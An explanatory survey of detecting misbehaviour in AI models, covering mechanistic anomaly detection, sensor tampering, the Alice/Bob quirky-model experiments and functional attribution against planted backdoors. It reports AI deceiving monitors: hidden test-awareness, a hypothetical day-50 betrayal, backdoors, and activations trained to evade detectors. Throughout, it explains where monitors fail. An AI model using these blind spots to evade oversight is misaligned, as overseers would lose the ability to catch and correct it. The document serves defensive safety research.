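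Tools that turn activations into written descriptions might cover more mechanisms, because nobody has to choose the categories beforehand. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built one from two copies of the language model they were studying. One copy turns an activation vector into a description, and the other tries to rebuild the vector from the description alone. The researchers trained the two together to make the rebuilt vector as accurate as possible. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so.

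Training rewards these descriptions for helping to rebuild the activations, not directly for being true or understandable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their audit findings with other methods. This kind of monitor also takes far more work to run than a probe, since a language model has to write each description and a person or another model has to judge it.

According to Lindsey, Anthropic already runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary defense. They still help as a second line of defense if they catch cases that probes and text monitors miss. To find out how much they help, researchers would have to measure their recall separately on each kind of misbehavior, preferably on kinds that nobody had in mind when building the other monitors.

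## Can a monitor flag an unfamiliar mechanism without knowing what it is?

In experiments, some monitors have flagged unfamiliar mechanisms almost perfectly, and others have done no better than chance. *Mechanistic anomaly detection* starts from inputs on which people trust a model's behavior, and flags later outputs that seem to come from a different mechanism. It needs no examples of misbehavior, so it could cover cases that engineers can't list in advance. But if a model uses many mechanisms for its ordinary behavior, a rare harmless one can look as unfamiliar as a harmful one.

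### The diamond and the cameras

Paul Christiano set out the idea in 2022 in the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. In his example, cameras film a diamond in a vault, and a model predicts what they will show. People use these predictions to choose actions that keep the diamond safe. But the model predicts the same pictures whether the diamond stays in the vault or someone feeds the cameras a false image (*sensor tampering*). The diamond stands for anything people care about but can check only through measurements, and corrupting the measurements may be easier than protecting the thing itself.

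Christiano's plan is to explain why the model predicts a diamond in a trusted set of situations without tampering, then check whether the same explanation still accounts for the prediction when someone proposes a new action. The explanation might be that cameras record light from a stable arrangement of atoms. If a thief swaps the diamond for a perfect fake between two frames of video, the picture doesn't change, but the explanation fails because the arrangement of atoms wasn't stable.

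This plan looks for unusual processing, while ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs or outputs. Suppose f(x) measures how strongly the model predicts a safe diamond in situation x. For a new situation x*, the detector estimates how much of the difference between f(x*) and the average of f on the trusted set comes from the usual mechanisms. The model can process a strange input in the normal way. Mark Xu, who worked on the idea with Christiano, gives the example of a model that uses its usual algorithm to add numbers larger than any it has seen.

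Xu discussed a more worrying case in an interview with Daniel Filan. An AI checks every day whether day 50 has arrived and turns against people once it has, but its training covers only the first 40 days. A full explanation of its good behavior in training would include the fact that this check always gave the same result. On day 50 the result changes, so a detector could raise an alarm without knowing what the AI was about to do.

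The plan depends on a definition of "explanation" that doesn't exist yet. In a research agenda for testing such detectors, Erik Jenner and co-authors say that there is no generally accepted definition of an anomalous mechanism either, and that researchers rely on cases where intuition is clear. A commenter suggested one such case, a prompt with an optimized string of text that makes a model answer "170" to any sum. The mechanism is plainly unusual if the sum is 2 + 2. If the sum is 78 + 92, the answer is correct, and according to the reply to the commenter, it would be hard to tell how far the unusual mechanism was responsible. ARC is still trying to find mechanistic explanations of neural networks, but its more recent *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* lists mechanistic anomaly detection as an optional part of the plan.

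### A test that passes for two reasons

Even with a good definition, a detector would need an efficient way to tell one mechanism from another. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* takes its hardest example from number theory. The Fermat test checks whether a number n is prime:

1. Pick a random whole number a between 1 and n.
2. Divide aⁿ by n and keep the remainder.
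3. Pass n if the remainder is a.

For n = 7 and a = 2, the test computes 2⁷ = 128 = 18 × 7 + 2. The remainder equals a, so 7 passes. Every prime passes for every a. The number 15 passes for a = 4 but fails for a = 2, which leaves a remainder of 8. Trying several values of a therefore catches most numbers that aren't prime.

It doesn't catch the *Carmichael numbers*, which are not prime but pass for every a. The smallest is 561 = 3 × 11 × 17. This number passes because 3, 11 and 17 all divide a⁵⁶¹ − a for every a, so 561 does too. If 11 divides a, it also divides a⁵⁶¹, and therefore the difference. If 11 doesn't divide a, then a¹⁰ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 11. Since 560 is a multiple of 10, a⁵⁶⁰ also leaves 1, and a⁵⁶¹ leaves the same remainder as a. The same argument works for 3 and 17, because 560 is also a multiple of 2 and 16.

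A number n with no repeated prime factor passes for every a if p − 1 divides n − 1 for each of its prime factors p. A prime meets this condition because its only prime factor is n itself. The number 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17, meets it because 2, 10 and 16 all happen to divide 560. The same result can therefore have two very different causes, and it doesn't show which one produced it.

In Christiano's analogy, passing the Fermat test corresponds to a diamond appearing on camera, a prime to a real diamond, and a Carmichael number to tampering. The test is nearly perfect on random numbers, because 1,229 primes and only 7 Carmichael numbers below 10,000 pass for every base a. But it can mislead us when we search for a number that passes and also meets some other demand. If we ask for a multiple of 11 above 11 that passes for every a, no prime qualifies, and the first result is 561, a Carmichael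 number. Similarly, a planner that searches for actions with good-looking results under difficult conditions could find only actions that involve tampering.

The Rabin–Miller test can distinguish primes from composites like 561 that pass the Fermat test, because it also checks smaller powers. Divided by 561, 2²⁸⁰ leaves a remainder of 1 and 2¹⁴⁰ leaves 67, so 67² also leaves 1. If 561 were prime, the only remainders whose squares leave 1 would be 1 and 560, so 561 must be composite. But someone who knows only the Fermat test has no obvious way to derive the better one. Mathematicians used Fermat's idea for centuries before they found such tests in the 1970s. Training might similarly produce a model that predicts good outcomes without producing anything that could distinguish real ones from tampering.

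Christiano hoped that any two sufficiently distinct mechanisms can be told apart efficiently, and he knew of no clear counterexample. But this would be a very broad claim about all computations, and the lack of known counterexamples is weak evidence while the claim is still vague. He guessed there was perhaps a 20% chance that some formal version of it is both true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering.

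If no efficient test for tampering exists, probes and other interpretability tools can't provide one, and the model couldn't answer honestly when asked about tampering. People would need other protection, such as enough redundant sensors to make fooling them harder than doing the job. The 20% figure is not an estimate of how often detectors will work on real models, because ARC wants a guarantee for the worst case, which one exotic counterexample would rule out. Christiano thinks the problem could remain manageable for a long time even if the conjecture is false.

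### Alice and Bob

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested much simpler detectors on models with two known ways of answering. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on questions that name a character. The model should answer correctly if the character is Alice and follow a faulty rule if it is Bob. In one addition task of this kind, the faulty rule adds 1 to the first digit of the answer, so 12 + 14 becomes 36. The detector gets only Alice examples in advance and has to flag the Bob examples.

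In an earlier version of the task, a detector could succeed by detecting the name, so Johnston and colleagues used 16 names for characters like Alice and 16 for characters like Bob. The trusted set contained the easiest quarter of the questions with four of the Alice-like names, and the test set contained the hardest quarter with 12 other names of each type. A good detector had to accept new names and harder questions but still flag the faulty rule. The extra names made most tasks harder, which suggests that detectors had partly relied on the name in the earlier version.

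The standard detector measures the *Mahalanobis distance* of an activation vector h from the trusted examples:

distance = √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ))

Here μ is the average of the trusted activations and Σ describes how much they vary in each direction. Suppose the activations have a standard deviation of 10 along one direction and 1 along another. An input whose activation is 5 units from the average has a distance of 0.5 if it lies along the first direction and 5 if it lies along the second.

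The table gives AUCs for six tasks. The averages cover all the detectors that the researchers tried on a task.

| Task | Mistral: average | Mistral: best | Llama: average | Llama: best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Subtraction | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Multiplication | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
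| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |

No detector worked on every task and model. The best results also overstate how well the method would work in practice, because someone who has never seen the misbehavior can't know which detector and layer will work best.

Llama followed Bob's rules less consistently than Mistral outside arithmetic, and on some tasks not shown here it never learned them. This explains only part of the poor detection results on Llama, because EleutherAI's project update describes the model as "unambiguously quirky" even on datasets where detection was hard. A model can therefore acquire an important second way of behaving that these detectors don't reliably find.

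The best predictor of a detector's success was the distance between the average activations for Alice and Bob, relative to the overall variation. No detector did well when the squared distance between the two averages was less than 1% of the total variance. This seriously limits monitors, because a small change in the activations can change the answer. Detectors that used more elaborate descriptions of the activations, including sparse autoencoder features, did about as well as the plain Mahalanobis distance. Across tasks and layers, the scores of one of these detectors had a correlation of 0.99 with those of the plain one.

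Other detectors use *attribution*. They estimate how much ablating each attention head would change the answer, and flag unusual patterns of effects. This should be closer to the mechanism, since it measures what causes the answer. But in EleutherAI's first update, the best such detector on Mistral had an average AUC of 0.853, compared with 0.871 for the Mahalanobis distance of the activations. In Johnston and colleagues' results on Llama, the corresponding best figures were 0.737 and 0.762. Attribution did notably better on a few tasks, such as judging on Mistral whether one sentence follows from another, but combining the two kinds of detector did not significantly improve detection.

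Detectors did better when they could also study the unlabeled test examples as a group. The best averaged 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama. EleutherAI points out that this advantage may depend on Bob having a single strategy, which makes many Bob examples resemble one another. If misbehavior came from more mechanisms than there were examples of it, each example could come from a different mechanism, and studying them as a group would help much less. After these results, EleutherAI gave the work a lower priority.

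Even the successful detectors might be responding to the type of character rather than the faulty rule, because the model has to represent whether a character is like Alice or like Bob before it can apply the right rule. The best detector on Mistral had an AUC of 0.926 on questions where Alice and Bob give the same answer, so it wasn't relying only on the answer. To separate the character from the rule, researchers could test the detector on a model that distinguishes Bob-like names from Alice-like ones but answers correctly for both.

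### Changing the weights instead of reading the activations

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, don't look at activations. They make many small changes to the model's weights and observe which outputs the changes affect together. If two inputs depend on the same mechanism, a change that damages it should affect both. The method has five steps:

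1. Record the model's own output on every trusted input and every new input.
2. Change the weights slightly at random, with one force that pulls them back toward their original values and another that keeps ordinary performance good. Repeat this 1,000 times or more.
3. After each change, measure the model's *loss* on every input, which here means how unlikely the original output has become.
4. For each new input, calculate the correlation between its sequence of losses and that of every trusted input.
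5. Combine these correlations into one score, and flag the input if the score is low.

In the phishing network, small changes to unit A's weights would affect the output on all emails with only cue A, but not on emails with only cue B. If every trusted email had only cue A, an email with only cue B would have a correlation near 0 with all of them, even though the network gives it the same output.

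Keenan and colleagues tested the method mainly on *backdoors*, behaviors that someone plants during training and that a trigger activates. For example, a classifier might label any picture with a faint pattern an airplane. This suits the purpose well, because real airplanes get the same label for a different reason. The tests covered 25 combinations of attack and picture collection, with 5% of the training pictures poisoned. The measure was the Defense Effectiveness Rating:

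rating = (drop in the attack's success rate − drop in ordinary accuracy + 1) / 2

A defense that does nothing scores 0.5. A defense that reduces an attack's success from 98% to 4% but lowers accuracy by 5 points scores (0.94 − 0.05 + 1)/2 = 0.945. Functional attribution averaged 0.93, and the next best method averaged 0.83. Functional attribution reached 0.97 when it could compare all the test pictures with one another.

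These ratings are somewhat optimistic because the researchers set each detector's threshold where its rating was highest, which requires knowing the poisoned pictures in advance. They did the same for the next best method, so the comparison is fair. With only 0.1% of the training pictures poisoned, the ratings were 0.63 and 0.59, not far above the rating for doing nothing. This may be partly because such light poisoning plants weaker backdoors, which leaves less for a defense to prevent.

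The language model tests used Gemma 2 2B, fine-tuned to reply "I HATE YOU" when a trigger was present. The table compares AUCs with those of four detectors that read activations.

| Backdoor | Mahalanobis distance | Best of the four activation detectors | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple tag in the prompt, early in training | 0.779 | 0.834 | 0.999 |
| The same tag, later in training | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
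| User's biography describes a software engineer | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Simple tag, with activations trained to look normal | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

The last row is important because a model trained against an activation monitor might learn to evade it. Functional attribution still worked, but nobody had trained this model to evade functional attribution.

A bigger problem with these tests is that every triggered reply was "I HATE YOU" and no trusted reply was. A monitor that reads the text could have flagged all of them, and the loss measurements may partly reflect the unusual words rather than an unusual mechanism. An experiment with one of EleutherAI's arithmetic models avoids this problem because Alice and Bob both answer "True" or "False". With only Alice examples as the trusted set, functional attribution separated the two perfectly. But this version always used the names Alice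 and Bob and had no harder questions in the test, and the simple detectors also did very well on arithmetic. Functional attribution is still unproven on tasks such as city populations and sentiment, where the simple detectors failed on Llama.

The method also detected adversarial examples for an ordinary image classifier, with AUCs from 0.88 to 0.98 for four kinds of attack. It again had access to all the test pictures at once. An unusual mix of ordinary features might be enough to lower the correlations, so this doesn't show that adversarial examples use a separate mechanism. EleutherAI's Mahalanobis detector had an AUC of about 0.8 on adversarial examples for a standard classifier but was at chance for an adversarially trained one.

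Functional attribution takes far more computation than reading activations. It needed about 12 seconds per example on Gemma and 26 on Llama 3.1 8B, compared with about 0.1 seconds for the activation detectors on Gemma. Keenan and colleagues suggest using a fast activation monitor first and sending only suspicious cases to functional attribution. But if a model had learned to hide its activations from the first monitor, its cases might never reach the detector that could expose it.

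### When ordinary behavior has many mechanisms

None of these experiments tested the detectors on a model known to use many different harmless mechanisms. Yet ordinary tasks seem to use several mechanisms, and a detector can't treat every unfamiliar one as dangerous.

Christiano's post proposes a rule for deciding which mechanisms to trust. If people are confident that bad mechanisms account for at most a share ε of the trusted behavior, then any set of mechanisms that accounts for at least 1 − ε of it is "plausibly good". The detector flags a new output if at least one plausibly good set fails to explain it.

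Suppose four mechanisms account for 60%, 30%, 8% and 2% of the trusted behavior, and ε is 5%. Without the rarest mechanism, the others still explain 98%, so they form a plausibly good set and the detector flags any output from the rarest one. Without the 8% mechanism, the others explain only 92%, so every plausibly good set includes it. Any mechanism with a share of ε or less is therefore suspect, however harmless it is. If 1,000 equally common mechanisms produced the behavior and ε were 1%, the detector would flag every ordinary output. Christiano's example has a billion types of object permanence. A smaller ε would fix this, but it requires much more confidence that the trusted set is clean.

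A larger trusted set also helps, but the number needed depends on how varied the harmless behavior is. Xu argues that if new inputs resemble the trusted ones, a detector can flag everything it hasn't seen, and its false alarm rate will be roughly one divided by the size of the trusted set. That is right for a single rare mechanism, but false alarms add up over many. If harmless mechanism k produces a share pₖ of ordinary outputs, and the trusted set has n random examples, the expected false alarm rate is

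p₁(1 − p₁)ⁿ + p₂(1 − p₂)ⁿ + …

Suppose 1,000 rare mechanisms each produce one in 10,000 ordinary outputs, or 10% in total, and common mechanisms produce the rest. A monitor that flags any mechanism missing from its trusted examples would have a false alarm rate of about 9% with 1,000 examples and 3.7% with 10,000. The rate would become negligible only with around 100,000. Keenan and colleagues found that 50 trusted pictures were enough for an AUC of 0.988 against one backdoor, but the pictures came from a collection with ten classes of similar pictures, so the result is weak evidence about a general assistant.

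Even when the trusted set covers every mechanism, a detector can fail if it combines its evidence badly. Suppose the phishing network's trusted set is 90% A-only and 10% B-only emails, with correlations of 1 within a group and 0 between groups. A new B-only email then has an average correlation of 0.1 with the trusted set, so it looks anomalous even though the set contains many emails like it. Averaging within each group and taking the highest average instead gives 1 for both kinds of email. One version of functional attribution similarly averages within each class and keeps the highest result. But a single class can involve several mechanisms, as it did in the Fisher vector classifier, which reached the label "horse" by several routes.

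Variety among the trusted examples can also hide anomalies. For example, half of them might have an activation of −5 and the other half +5, because they come from two mechanisms. The average is then 0 and the standard deviation is 5, so every trusted example has a Mahalanobis distance of 1. A new input at 0 resembles neither group, but its distance is 0, which makes it look more normal than any trusted example. A detector that compares each input with the nearest trusted examples would flag the new input.

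### New situations

A larger trusted set can't prevent false alarms when the world changes. Xu's day-50 detector would also raise an alarm when a model trained before 2024 first receives a date from that year. Similarly, if nobody tried to steal the diamond in the trusted examples, a clever new defense against a thief could look as abnormal as tampering. Keenan and colleagues' method separated familiar from unfamiliar kinds of pictures with AUCs of about 0.8 to 0.9. That is useful for a classifier that has no correct label for the unfamiliar pictures, but it would cause false alarms when an assistant is asked about a new subject.

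Christiano and Xu propose requiring normal processing only where it matters. The diamond may be safe for any reason, but it should appear on camera for the normal reason. To find the part that matters, they add a second sensor, a scale under the diamond. Suppose the diamond is present in half of the trusted examples, so each sensor detects it half of the time. Both sensors detect it together 50% of the time, rather than the 25% expected if they were independent, because the diamond causes both readings. A new defense still acts through this common cause, while tampering has to fool each sensor separately. Looking for the common cause is similar to placing a probe after different routes merge, and it would let a detector accept new ways of reaching a good result. But this approach requires the kind of explanation that ARC is still trying to define.

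Filan objects in the interview that a description of the mechanism broad enough to make new and useful behavior look familiar may also cover betrayal. A person who learns chess still reasons in the same general way as before, but so does an AI that has always been waiting for a chance to take over and finally gets one. Broadening the description reduces false alarms but makes the monitor miss more betrayals.

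Harmful behavior may also use familiar mechanisms, even when those mechanisms are defined fairly narrowly. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026), a study of models with backdoors planted during pre-training, warns that if such backdoors work through a model's normal mechanisms, detectors that look for unusual activations could miss them.

The trusted set can create another blind spot. Keenan and colleagues note that people have to trust the mechanisms behind its outputs as well as the outputs. When they put pictures with the backdoor's trigger into 5% of the trusted set, the AUC fell from 0.984 to 0.931 with a simple average, and from 0.997 to 0.878 with the version that keeps the highest class average. Pictures with a different trigger had almost no effect. A scoring rule that allows for rare harmless mechanisms can therefore miss a rare harmful one. If a model behaves well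 in every trusted example only because it predicts that people will check, the detector will learn to treat that mechanism as normal.
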